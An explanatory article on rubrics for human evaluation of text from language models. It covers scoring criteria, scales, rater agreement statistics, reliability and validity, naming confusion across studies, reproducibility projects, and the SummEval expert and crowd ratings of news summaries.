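# Rubrics for Human Evaluation of Generated Text

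## What a rubric contains and how it is tested

A rubric is a set of criteria with instructions for scoring a text on each one. The word comes from the Latin for red, because monks opened each section of a copied book with a large red letter. Specialists who marked school essays later adopted it for their scoring rules, according to James Popham's *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997), an article for teachers. Researchers now apply rubrics to text from language models, such as discharge letters, answers to patients' questions, and summaries of news and hospital records.

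Text of this kind rarely has one correct form. Two good summaries of the same record may have almost no sentences in common, so a program that scores a summary by the words it shares with a reference summary can easily give a good one a low score. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain*. They found such word-overlap measures insufficient for clinical summaries and treated human judgement as the gold standard. They also warned that human evaluation is slow and expensive, and that raters given vague instructions fill the gaps with their own beliefs about the task.

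### The parts of a rubric

Popham divides a rubric into three parts: the criteria, a description of each level of quality, and a strategy for arriving at scores. Anyone evaluating machine-written text must also choose a scale and raters, and decide what the raters may consult while rating.

For example, in *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, Kara and Işık (2026) put 30 common questions about recovery from a back operation to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Without knowing which model had produced which answer, three neurosurgeons scored all 90 answers for accuracy, clarity, completeness, relevance and patient safety. A written guide gave an anchor (a description of what the score means) for every point on the scale from 1 to 4. For completeness, a 1 meant that major relevant information was missing, and a 4 meant that the answer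 covered all important aspects.

Anchors matter more than the names of the criteria. In this guide, an accuracy score of 2 covers answers with an important error or omission, and a safety score of 1 covers answers that leave out important warning signs. Omitting one warning sign can lower an answer's scores for accuracy, completeness and safety, although the score sheet lists these as separate qualities.

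Most rubrics give every criterion the same number of levels. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) point out that this makes a rubric easy to construct but may reduce its validity, because clarity and completeness, for example, may not both have exactly four distinguishable levels. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes an exception, the PDSQI-9, a nine-criterion rubric for summaries of patient records. Physicians using it score most criteria from 1 to 5 but answer only yes or no on stigmatizing language. Adding levels does not solve the problem, since Croxford and colleagues associate longer scales with more disagreement among reviewers.

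The meaning of "accurate" depends on what raters may consult. Physicians using the PDSQI-9 have the original notes, so "accurate" means true to those notes, and they do not count it as an error if a summary repeats a doctor's mistake. Kara and Işık's surgeons had no answer key and judged answers against published evidence and accepted practice. For them "accurate" meant factually correct, so a widespread mistake would have counted against an answer.

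A rubric also needs a rule for combining scores. Kara and Işık added the scores for clarity, completeness, relevance and safety, weighted equally, into a total between 4 and 16. An answer with three 4s and a 1 for safety therefore totals 13, the same as an answer with three 3s and a 4 for safety. Averaging over raters can hide a low score in the same way. At a late stage, Kara and Işık added a screening rule that flagged any answer that at least one surgeon had rated 2 or lower on accuracy or safety. It flagged two of the 90 answers, one on showering and one on wound discharge, both with average scores of at least 3. Nobody adjudicated whether the surgeon who gave the low rating had seen a danger or misjudged the answer.

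### One score or several, one text or two

Kara and Işık's scheme is what Popham calls analytic, meaning that the rater scores each criterion in turn. In a holistic scheme, the rater considers all the criteria together and gives one overall score. Holistic scoring is quicker, but a reader of the results cannot tell whether a 2 means a false statement or a muddled paragraph.

Both schemes usually rest on absolute rating, in which a rater scores one text on its own. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, reports that 82 of 147 studies of generated text used Likert scales, which are ordered scales such as 1 to 5. These scales can fail to separate texts at either end. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) gives the example of a rater who gives a garbled weather report the lowest possible score, then sees a worse one and cannot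 score it any lower. With current models, scores tend to crowd at the top instead (a ceiling effect). In Kara and Işık's study, 207 of the 270 individual accuracy ratings were 4s. Some researchers have replaced the numbered boxes with a slider, which raters prefer, but *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites a comparison in which both kinds of scale led to similar results.

In comparative rating, the rater sees two texts and decides which is better on a criterion, and perhaps by how much. In a variant called best-worst scaling, raters pick the best and worst texts from a small set. The same survey describes this method as efficient and reliable. Comparison avoids the ceiling effect, since a rater can still prefer one of two excellent texts. However, it cannot show whether either text is good enough to use, because the better of two summaries may still be dangerous.

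### Counting claims: a worked example

Evaluators can score some criteria by counting. Suppose a source text holds 10 important facts, and a summary makes 12 claims. Eight claims each correctly state a different important fact, three are true but unimportant, and one is false. Completeness is the share of important facts that the summary includes, 8/10. Correctness is the share of claims that are true, 11/12. Conciseness is the share of claims that are both true and important, 8/12. Small edits change the three scores as follows.

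| Edit to the summary | Completeness | Correctness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8/10 = 80% | 11/12 = 91.7% | 8/12 = 66.7% |
| Add a missing important fact | 9/10 = 90% | 12/13 = 92.3% | 9/13 = 69.2% |
| Add a true, unimportant claim | 8/10 = 80% | 12/13 = 92.3% | 8/13 = 61.5% |
| Cut a true, unimportant claim | 8/10 = 80% | 10/11 = 90.9% | 8/11 = 72.7% |
| Cut the false claim | 8/10 = 80% | 11/11 = 100% | 8/11 = 72.7% |
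| Cut a true, important claim | 7/10 = 70% | 10/11 = 90.9% | 7/11 = 63.6% |

Any of these scores can mislead when read alone. Adding true but trivial claims raises correctness and lowers conciseness. Twelve more such claims would raise correctness to 23/24, or 95.8%, even though the false claim would remain. A summary consisting of one true, important sentence would score 100% on correctness and conciseness but only 10% on completeness.

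The count also depends on decisions that the score doesn't show. Someone had to choose the 10 important facts and decide where one claim ends and the next begins. A wrong drug dose lowers the score as much as a wrong weekday, unless the rubric gives facts different weights, as some checklists do.

Shuffling the 12 claims into random order would leave all three fractions unchanged but make the summary nearly unreadable. Structure depends on how the claims are arranged, so raters can't measure it by checking claims one by one. Language poses a similar problem. A rater can count spelling mistakes but not clarity, which depends on the reader. The PDSQI-9 therefore mixes counts with descriptions. Its anchors for thoroughness and accuracy largely count omissions and errors, while its anchors for organization describe what the rater should see, such as a logical order or a logical grouping but not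 both.

Even when a rubric defines its scores by counting omissions, the score may not match the fraction of facts included. On the PDSQI-9, a summary with more than one "pertinent" omission, meaning a missing fact that the reader would need to act on, gets the lowest score for thoroughness. If both missing facts in the example were pertinent, the 80% summary would score 1 out of 5, the same as a summary that left out nine.

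### Whether raters agree

If two raters give the same verdict on 90% of texts, that sounds impressive until one asks how often they would have matched by luck. Many agreement coefficients correct for this with one general form:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For example, two raters might each label texts "accurate" or "not accurate" and match on 90% of them. If each says "accurate" half the time, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and the coefficient is (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.80. If each says "accurate" 90% of the time, chance would produce 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% agreement, and the same 90% match gives a coefficient of only 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC2, two common coefficients of this kind, estimate chance agreement differently, so they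 can give conflicting results on the same ratings.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts. The rest comes from the raters, who may differ in strictness, disagree about a particular text, or score differently from day to day. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, illustrate the underlying ratio with six spinal measurements in which the true values have a variance of 9.6 and the errors a variance of 12.8. Reliability is 9.6/(9.6 + 12.8) = 0.43, so more than half of the variation is error. They suggest calling values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent.

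The ICC falls when the texts are all alike, even if the raters hardly differ, because there is little true variation to detect. If one rater always scores exactly a point below another, they agree perfectly under the *consistency* version of the ICC but not under the *absolute agreement* version. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend reporting both when they differ, since the gap indicates that some raters are systematically harsher. Constant harshness doesn't affect the ranking of models that all face the same raters, but it can change which texts reach a pass mark.

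Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022) note in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that the interrater reliability of a single dataset can be labeled anywhere from poor to almost perfect depending on the coefficient, which lets researchers choose one that gives a flattering result.

### One rater or the average of several

The biggest source of confusion is whether an ICC describes one rater or a panel. Averaging the scores of k raters leaves the differences between texts intact and divides the error variance by k. If r is the reliability of one rater, then r is the true share of the variance and 1 − r the error share, so the reliability of the average is r / (r + (1 − r)/k). Multiplying top and bottom by k gives the usual form:

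R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Kara and Işık published both figures, and they fit the formula. Accuracy ratings had an ICC of 0.250 for a single surgeon. For three surgeons the formula gives 0.75/1.5 = 0.500, which is what they reported. The ICC for relevance rose from 0.154 with one surgeon to 0.353 with three. By the same formula, raising the ICC for accuracy to 0.75, the bottom of Koo and Li's "good" band, would take nine surgeons. *Better Together*, a study of a rubric for written intelligence reports, tried panels of many sizes and measured reliabilities of 0.498 for two raters, 0.608 for three and 0.897 for fifteen. Working from the two-rater figure, the formula predicts 0.60 for three raters and 0.88 for fifteen.

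The Spearman-Brown formula also explains why *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* reports an ICC of 0.867 but a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.575 for the same instrument, the PDSQI-9. The ICC is for scores averaged across five raters. Applied in reverse, the formula gives a reliability of about 0.57 for a single physician, almost the same as the alpha. A hospital that plans to have one clinician check each summary should expect the lower number.

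*Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), another survey, says that agreement on generated text usually falls below the level considered acceptable on most scales, and that many papers do not report it. Low agreement may mean that the criterion is badly defined, or that the texts do not reliably differ on it. More detailed scoring rules generally raise agreement, as Popham observed of school exams. But competent readers sometimes differ about what is clear, and the survey relays a caution that language is too varied for the highest possible agreement to be the right target.

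### Whether the criteria move together

Unlike the ICC, which compares raters, Cronbach's alpha compares criteria. It measures internal consistency, or how closely scores on a rubric's criteria rise and fall together from text to text. When the criteria have similar spread, the formula is the same as for averaged raters, with k as the number of criteria and r as the average correlation between them. With an average correlation of 0.3, nine criteria give an alpha of 0.79 and three give 0.56, so a long rubric can have a respectable alpha even when its criteria are only modestly correlated.

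A high alpha is not necessarily a good sign, because a rubric with separate scores for separate qualities is supposed to measure those qualities separately. Scores may move together because two anchors overlap, because a model that writes accurately also tends to write clearly, or because a rater's general impression affects every score (a halo effect), and alpha does not distinguish between these causes.

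In Kara and Işık's figures, the reliabilities of clarity, completeness, relevance and safety averaged about 0.23 for one surgeon. The reliability of their sum would also be roughly 0.23 if the four were unrelated qualities, while the formula would give 0.55 if they were four readings of a single quality with independent errors. The actual figure was 0.524. This suggests the surgeons were mostly responding to a single quality, but the evidence is weak because there were only 90 answers and most of them scored near the top.

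Some studies also compute Cronbach's alpha with raters in place of criteria, which makes it equal to the consistency ICC for averaged raters. This is why the two coefficients are identical for seven of eight criteria in one table of the PDSQI-9 study (both are 0.791 for accuracy, for instance). Those alphas measure agreement among physicians, not whether the criteria belong together.

Factor analysis goes further than alpha by using the correlations between all the criteria to identify a smaller number of underlying qualities, called factors, that could have produced them. Each criterion gets a loading on each factor, which in the simplest case is the correlation between the two. On the PDSQI-9, organization (0.81) and citations (0.73) load on the same factor, while comprehensibility is almost alone on another (0.99). Organization and citations may not be one quality, though, because a factor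 can come from the sample of texts as easily as from the rubric. The developers deliberately produced good summaries with one model and bad ones with two weaker models, and the bad summaries may well have been bad in several ways at once.

### Whether the score measures what matters

All of this concerns reliability, which is whether scores are repeatable, rather than validity, which is whether they measure what they are supposed to. For example, raters who score summaries by counting words will agree almost perfectly, but their scores will provide almost no information about quality.

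Low reliability limits validity, but high reliability does not guarantee it. In classical test theory, the correlation between a score and any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. Accuracy ratings from one of Kara and Işık's surgeons had a reliability of 0.25, so they could correlate at most 0.5 with patients' later outcomes. The average of all three surgeons' ratings could correlate at most 0.71.

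Four kinds of evidence can support a rubric's validity. *Content* evidence concerns whether the criteria cover the right things, and developers usually gather it by asking experts. *Structural* evidence comes from factor analysis, which tests whether scores group in the way the rubric's headings imply. Researchers can also test *agreement with other measures* by comparing scores with a second rubric, a count of errors, or the intended quality of texts they made good or bad on purpose. *Prediction of use* concerns whether clinicians trust high-scoring texts, send them without corrections and save time with them. Croxford and colleagues complain that many clinical rubrics come with too little detail about their construction for anyone to judge their validity, and that some projects had a single evaluator.

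Prediction of use is the hardest to obtain because someone has to study how people use the text outside the rating exercise. Kara and Işık acknowledge that they lack it. They cut a 16-item questionnaire for patient leaflets to three items, added one on safety, and did not validate the result. Their prompt told the models to mention warning signs, so the safety scores reflect what the models write when asked. They also collected no patient outcomes, so the average safety score of 3.8 out of 4 does not show whether readers would have called the surgeon in time.

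## What published studies call their criteria

In Kara and Işık's study, surgeons scored accuracy, clarity, completeness, relevance and safety. Another team could give the same five qualities different names, or use the same names but ask its raters something different. Several groups of researchers have reviewed published studies to find out how common these mismatches are.

Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, found that 165 of the 578 papers from the two main specialist meetings on language generation between 2000 and 2019 reported a human evaluation. Counting each criterion separately, these papers contained 478 evaluations, which used 204 different names for their criteria. Nine of the ten authors then worked out from each paper what the raters had actually judged and grouped the evaluations that seemed to concern the same quality,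 which gave 71 distinct criteria.

So about two thirds of the names were surplus. Names with several meanings are a worse problem for anyone comparing results. "Fluency" had 15 meanings, "readability" 10, "coherence" eight, and "correctness", "accuracy", "clarity" and "informativeness" four each. Each of those last four sometimes referred to whether the content was correct given the input. Some researchers who reported fluency had asked about grammar, some about whether a person could have written the text, and some about several things at once.

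Readers could tell what a criterion meant if papers defined it, but papers gave no definition for 279 of the 478 evaluations. They omitted the question that raters answered for 311 and did not name the criterion for 98. Among the questions that papers did include, Howcroft and colleagues found 50 that mixed two or more criteria, such as how grammatical and readable a text is. A rater who finds a text grammatical but hard to read has no right answer to that question, and two raters may weigh the criteria differently.

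The figure of 71 is uncertain. When the nine annotators independently classified ten test papers, their Krippendorff's alpha for the choice of criterion was 0.12, barely above chance. Even the five who agreed best with everyone else reached only 0.25. The nine annotators revised their guidelines once more before the final round but did not test agreement again. Agreement was low partly because an annotator could assign several criteria to one name, which makes an exact match harder. Mostly, though, low agreement among specialists who spent 25 to 30 minutes on each paper supports their main complaint that nobody can tell from these papers what the raters judged.

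The sample ends before the current generation of language models, but four years later Belz, Mille and colleagues found in *QCET* that researchers still used widely differing names and definitions. Conferences now ask authors to complete reporting checklists. But *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), an analysis of recent evaluations of long texts, found that reviewers rarely check the answers and that important details of study design still go unreported.

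### Three questions that identify a criterion

If names are unreliable, researchers need another way to tell whether two evaluations assess the same quality. Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020), in *Disentangling the properties of human evaluation methods*, proposed a classification for this purpose. The current version is in Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*. It adds 455 evaluations from 120 papers published between 2022 and 2024 to the earlier 478, and arranges 111 criteria in a tree (114 in a shorter conference version from the same year). Researchers find a criterion's place in the tree by answering three questions.

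The first is the *frame of reference*, which is what the rater has to compare the text with. The rater may judge the text on its own or against the input, a reference text, or something outside the system, such as medical knowledge or how quickly a user finishes a task.

The next distinction is the *type of quality*, which can be correctness, goodness or a feature. Correctness criteria rest on countable errors, so a perfect text has none. For goodness criteria, nobody can say in general what a perfect text would look like. A fluent paragraph, for example, can always be made a little more fluent. Feature criteria cover properties such as length and formality, where more is sometimes better and sometimes worse.

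The last question is which *aspect* of the text the rater judges: its form, its content, or both together.

Applied to "fluency" and "correctness", the questions separate qualities that the two names run together.

| What raters judge | Compared with | Type | Aspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical errors | Nothing else | Correctness | Form |
| How well the text flows | Nothing else | Goodness | Whole text |
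| Whether the content makes sense | Nothing else | Correctness | Content |
| Contradictions of the source | The input | Correctness | Content |
| Factual errors | Outside knowledge | Correctness | Content |

Belz and colleagues reserve the name "fluency" for the criterion in the second row. They cite one paper that defines fluency as being "grammatical and syntactically well-formed", which is the criterion in the first row, and another that requires both good grammar and correct logic, which combines the criteria in two rows. A grammatical but choppy paragraph can meet the first row's criterion and fail the second's.

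"Correctness" can refer to any row except the second. The last two rows matter most for clinical text, and they distinguish "accurate" on the PDSQI-9 from "accurate" in Kara and Işık's study.

When a criterion's name, its definition and the question put to raters don't match, Belz and colleagues classify the criterion by the question, since that is what raters respond to. For example, one study reported "naturalness" but asked whether a native speaker could have produced the sentence, so they classify its criterion as native-speaker likeness. They consider naturalness to depend on context. A native speaker might well ask whether your bank account is overdrawn, but not while giving cooking instructions.

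The classification makes disagreements easier to locate, but the low agreement among Howcroft's annotators suggests that people may apply it inconsistently. Even its creators' 2025 overview of repeated experiments, discussed below, lists one study's "meaning preservation" as a judgement of form in one table and of content in another.

### Health studies

Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare*, collected 142 studies in which people judged health-related text from language models. They sorted the criteria into 17 dimensions under five headings, whose initials spell QUEST. "Quality of information" includes accuracy, relevance and comprehensiveness. "Understanding and reasoning" covers whether the model understood the question and reasoned logically, and "expression style and persona" covers clarity and empathy. Bias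 and fabrication come under "safety and harm", and user satisfaction under "trust and confidence". They adapted most of the definitions from a general dictionary.

QUEST is useful as a list of things an evaluator might forget, such as whether information is up to date or whether a model recognises its own limits, but its criteria overlap. A rater could mark a summary down in three places for leaving out a drug allergy. Tam and colleagues list "omission" as a concept related to accuracy and "completeness" as one related to comprehensiveness, and their definition of falsification, under safety and harm, includes "omitting critical details of facts".

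Conciseness has a similar problem. QUEST places it under clarity, with readability and fluency, but its definition of relevance also rules out unnecessary information. A true but trivial claim, which lowered conciseness in the earlier worked example, would therefore lower relevance in QUEST. "Consistency" in QUEST means that a model answers similar questions in similar ways, while consistency with the input in Belz's classification means that a text does not contradict its source. A model that gives the same wrong summary every time would do well on QUEST's criterion and badly on Belz's.

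These overlaps come from the studies themselves, since Tam and colleagues were sorting what others had done. Their 17 dimensions are therefore not evidence that raters can distinguish 17 qualities. Many of the evaluations they reviewed were also small. In studies of clinical decision support, arguably the riskiest use, the medians were two raters and 22 texts. Tam and colleagues found 41 studies in which raters reportedly did not know where a text came from, 20 in which they reportedly did, and 80 with no information on this.

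*Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) is a narrower review, covering the kind of text that most clinical rubrics are meant for. It examined 30 studies published up to June 2024, 20 of which used human raters. The criteria fall into three main families, each present in 12 studies: readability, factual correctness, and whether the summary gives adequate information for its purpose.

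The third family, which includes "completeness", has the most confused vocabulary. The reviewers list relevance, completeness, capture of critical information, adequacy, informativeness, omission or insertion, comprehensiveness, and effectiveness. No label appears in more than two studies, and some differ widely in meaning. For example, a summary is relevant but incomplete if it contains only relevant facts but omits half of those that matter.

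Shared protocols would help, but only three of the 20 studies followed one. Two of those used SummEval, a protocol for rating news summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

The reviewers also checked how the ratings were made:

| Among the 20 studies with human raters | Studies |
|---|---|
| Had at least two raters per document | 10 |
| Reported agreement between raters | 4 |
| Reported hiding the source of texts from raters | 6 |
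| Rated 2 to 50 documents | 10 |
| Rated 50 to 100 documents | 6 |
| Rated more than 100 documents | 2 |
| Did not give the number of documents | 2 |

Bednarczyk and colleagues count the 14 studies that did not report blinding as lacking it, although raters in some of them may have been blinded. Blinding matters most when raters compare a model with a doctor, because a physician who knows which summary the model wrote may judge it more harshly or more leniently. The figure for agreement between raters is less ambiguous. Ten teams had the ratings they needed to compute it, and at most four did. One of the four reported a Pearson correlation, which ignores any constant gap between a harsh rater and a lenient one.

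Samples this small can be used to compare average readability, but they give little information about rare and dangerous errors. If raters find no such error in 50 summaries, the true rate could still be as high as about 6% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Only one of the 30 studies analysed risks to patient safety. Three assessed some aspect of clinical use, such as how much time clinicians thought they would save or how easy a summary was to revise.

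### What happens when someone repeats an evaluation

A badly described evaluation might still give a dependable result. The direct test is to repeat it with new raters. ReproHum, a project involving laboratories in several countries, set out to do this systematically.

*Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023) describes a project to repeat published experiments that ran into problems before it had collected any ratings. Only 13% of the papers the team considered had low enough barriers to repetition and enough obtainable information. The team then found flaws in all but one of the experiments it selected, which cast doubt on whether they were worth repeating, and it had to redesign the project.

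The organisers had first tried to match every detail of the original experiments, but they decided this was infeasible and that a sound result ought to survive minor differences. In the revised design, a laboratory repeats the rating of one criterion on one dataset instead of a whole study. Two laboratories work on each experiment without talking to each other, using materials from the original authors. If a detail is missing, the organisers agree on a substitute for both laboratories to use. Each team also records its procedure on a standard form derived from *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), so that others can compare the experiments.

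*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest results, from eight new repeats of six experiments. The last column below gives the number of pairs of systems ranked in the same order as in the original experiment. Where two laboratories have finished, it gives both counts.

| Criterion | What raters did | Pairs in the same order |
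|---|---|---|
| Readability | Scored questions and answers about children's stories from 1 to 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Factual truth | Said whether definitions of scientific terms contained an error | 1 of 3 |
| Informativeness | Picked the best and worst of four summaries | 6 of 6 |
| Meaning preservation | Scored rewritten sentences from 0 to 100 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality | Ranked two summaries | 1 of 1; 0 of 1 |
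| Meaning preservation | Chose which of two texts was closer in meaning to the input | 6 of 6; 6 of 6 |

Five of the eight repeats preserved the whole ranking, and the other three changed it substantially. In the 0-to-100 experiment, the system with the highest score in the original study (90) had the lowest in the repeat (46). In the factual truth experiment, where a definition counted as wrong only if both raters said so, one system's error rate rose from 16% to 57% while another's fell from 67% to 54%. With only two raters, who had to look up unfamiliar scientific terms, checking facts was not necessarily more objective than judging overall quality.

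The organisers also had language models repeat the three experiments whose results conflicted. The models' results agreed with the original study on factual truth and with one of the two repeats on overall quality, but were inconclusive for the third experiment. Belz and colleagues treat this as a hint about which human panel was unusual, though a weak one, since language models can share a panel's bias as easily as its good judgement.

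Rankings can stay the same even when scores change, particularly with only two or three systems, so comparing the scores themselves is a stricter test. The organisers use a coefficient of variation, which is the spread between the original and repeated scores as a percentage of their average, corrected for small samples. They call values up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium, and anything higher poor. Of the 26 experiments for which they have gathered results over three years, eight fall below 10, 13 between 10 and 30, and five above 30, though these figures mix comparisons of two studies with comparisons of three.

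A criterion's name is a poor guide to where it will fall. Three experiments on informativeness fell at 1, 7 and 56, and three on fluency at 10, 22 and 27. Conciseness (20) and coverage (28), which are closest to the criteria in clinical rubrics, each appear only once.

Design seems to matter more. Experiments with many raters and few possible answers tended to repeat well, and comparative ratings did somewhat better than absolute ones, with average variation of 16 against 23. The two worst results came from asking raters to count redundancies in one experiment and contradicted facts in the other. This suggests that rubrics built on counting errors repeat poorly, though part of the variation may be arithmetic, since a difference of one error is a large percentage when the average count is close to zero. The 26 experiments differ in too many ways to show which design feature is responsible.

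These results also come from a minority of evaluations, those whose original authors agreed to take part and supplied very detailed information about their experiments, which most papers in the earlier surveys lacked. Evaluations that nobody could attempt to repeat may well be less reliable.

### Comparing two "completeness" scores

If summaries score 80% for completeness in one study and 60% in another, readers need to know what a complete summary would have contained in each before they can compare the systems.

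The summary in the earlier worked example scored 80% for completeness because it was measured against 10 important facts. Measured against all 200 facts in the record, its 11 true claims would make it 5.5% complete. QUEST's definition of completeness refers to the critical aspects of the user's query, so if the user had asked only for the patient's discharge dose and the summary gave it, a rater using that definition could reasonably call the summary fully complete.

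Belz and colleagues distinguish some of these cases. Their "absence of omissions" applies when a text should express everything in the input and nothing else, as when a program turns a table of weather data into sentences. They call it unsuitable for generating highlights, and the same reasoning applies to most clinical summaries, which are meant to leave things out. "Coverage of topics" is more lenient, since a summary that mentions a patient's diabetes but omits the insulin dose still covers the topic. A rubric for summaries must also specify which facts are important. If two studies leave this to their raters, they may measure different things even if their questions are identical.

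Even when two studies use the same question, their scores are not interchangeable. When the readability experiment above was repeated, the ranking stayed the same, but every score fell by between 0.57 and 0.94 on a five-point scale. The reference questions and answers scored 4.38 in the repeat, below the 4.71 that a machine received in the original study. Comparing these two scores would suggest that the machine was better, although both panels of raters preferred the reference texts.

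Comparing differences within each study is safer than comparing scores across studies. If both teams rated the same two systems on completeness and both preferred the first, that is evidence of a difference between the systems. But a half-point gap between teams that each rated only their own system could come entirely from the raters. Having one panel score both sets of texts would test this.

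## News summaries: quality ratings and counted facts

In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers and experts score the same summaries under the same instructions. They collected summaries of 100 CNN and *Daily Mail* news articles from 16 systems, most built between 2017 and 2019. Five crowd workers, hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and three experts scored each of the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Two of the experts had published papers on summarization, and the third had written a thesis on it.

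### Where the four criteria came from

Fabbri and colleagues took part of their wording from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of summarization contests run by NIST, the US standards agency. In 2006, DUC assessors gave each summary seven scores from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("very good"). Five were for language: grammaticality, non-redundancy, referential clarity (whether readers can tell who "he" or "it" is), focus, and structure and coherence. The other two were for content and overall quality. Dang, who wrote up the results for NIST, concluded from the overall scores that readability plays an important part in how good a summary seems.

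| SummEval criterion | What raters judged | Nearest DUC score |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Whether the sentences build into a well-organized account | Structure and coherence |
| Consistency | Whether the source supports every statement | None of the five language scores |
| Fluency | Whether each sentence is free of errors in grammar, capitalization and formatting | Grammaticality |
| Relevance | Whether the summary selects important content, without repetition or excess | Content, plus non-redundancy |

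SummEval has four scores where DUC had seven, and some faults no longer clearly belong under one score. DUC scored repetition separately, but SummEval counts it under relevance, although a sentence that repeats words might equally well lose points for fluency.

The definition of relevance is also narrower than the term suggests. It requires a summary to include *only* important information, but doesn't require it to include all the important information. Read literally, this is closer to conciseness than to completeness.

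### Experts and crowd workers

Fabbri and colleagues published three summaries of a story about a royal guard who slipped on a manhole cover, along with each panel's average scores.

| Summary | Raters | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well written and accurate | Experts | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| | Crowd | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Wrong facts, unclear pronouns | Experts | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
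| | Crowd | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Accurate, but repeats words and phrases | Experts | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| | Crowd | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The experts' scores show what is wrong with each summary. The crowd's scores all lie between 2.8 and 4.0, and the accurate but repetitive summary got a lower consistency score from them than the one with wrong facts. (The experts, for their part, penalized the repetition under fluency, even though the instructions put redundancy under relevance.)

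These examples are hand-picked, but the pattern holds across the whole dataset. The two panels' average scores had a correlation close to 0. Fabbri and colleagues suspected a halo effect, in which the crowd workers' view of a summary's overall quality shaped all four scores. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) also found that the crowd scored the four criteria almost interchangeably, while the experts distinguished between them.

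Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 among the crowd workers, slightly higher than the 0.41 among the experts in their first round. The crowd workers therefore weren't rating at random, but shared some view of the summaries that differed from the experts'.

In a second round, the experts reviewed scores that were more than two points apart and could see what the others had given. Their alpha rose to 0.71, which makes SummEval's expert ratings look dependable, but it measures agreement among people who had seen each other's scores. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure could pull scores toward the first-round average. When raters work alone, alpha is likely to be nearer 0.41.

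Agreement also depended on the criterion. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports alphas among the experts of 0.80 for consistency, 0.59 for fluency and 0.40 for relevance. The experts agreed least on whether a summary had selected the important content, which is the main task in summarizing.

For fluency, Haldar and colleagues calculated an alpha of −0.39 between the crowd and the experts, which is worse than chance. Two language models that they asked to apply the criteria also had negative alphas, −0.42 and −0.11. One possible reason is that the SummEval summaries are all in lower case, while the definition of fluency rules out capitalization errors. A rater who follows the definition literally has to mark down every summary. The experts evidently ignored the capitalization rule, since their fluency scores averaged about 4.7.

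### Do the four criteria measure four things?

Fabbri and colleagues published the experts' average scores for 17 systems (the 16, plus a second version of one of them). Those averages give the following correlations from system to system:

| | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Fluency | | | 0.79 |

The 0.97 correlation between consistency and fluency is weak evidence that the two criteria measure the same thing, because much of it comes from two systems that did far worse than the rest on both. Without them, it falls to 0.84. The other systems also had little room to differ on consistency, since 12 of the 17 averaged above 4.8. Some of them copied whole sentences from the article, which made their summaries unlikely to contradict it.

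The scores of GPT-2, one of the two outliers, are good evidence that the experts could tell the criteria apart. GPT-2, an early language model used here without any training on news summaries, scored 3.63 on coherence, a little above average, but only 3.40 on consistency, the second-lowest score. Its summaries read reasonably well but included claims that weren't in the article. A strong halo effect would have brought the two scores closer together.

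Correlations between system averages are usually higher than correlations between individual summaries, because averaging removes noise and a better system tends to be better at everything. So these figures probably overstate how closely the experts' scores were correlated across individual summaries.

### Counting facts instead

Raters who can't agree on how relevant a summary is may still agree on whether it mentions a particular fact. Nenkova and Passonneau based their 2004 evaluation method, the Pyramid method, on this idea.

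Suppose four people each summarize the same report of a football match. Annotators list the facts in the four summaries, treating different wordings of a fact as one fact. A fact's weight is the number of summaries that mention it. All four give the final score (weight 4), three mention an injury (3), two mention a disputed penalty (2), one mentions the attendance (1), and one mentions the weather (1). There are usually a few heavy facts and many light ones, which is why the weighted list is called a pyramid.

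A machine's summary that mentions the score, the penalty and the weather earns 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. The highest possible total for three facts is 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, so this summary scores 7/9, or 0.78. The weights come from what four people chose to write, so nobody has to decide how important the injury was, but someone has to write several summaries of every source text.

In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) simplified the method so that crowd workers could apply it to thousands of summaries. They used one reference summary for each source and gave all facts equal weight. Their dataset, RoSE, covers 28 systems and about 22,000 summaries of news articles and chat conversations.

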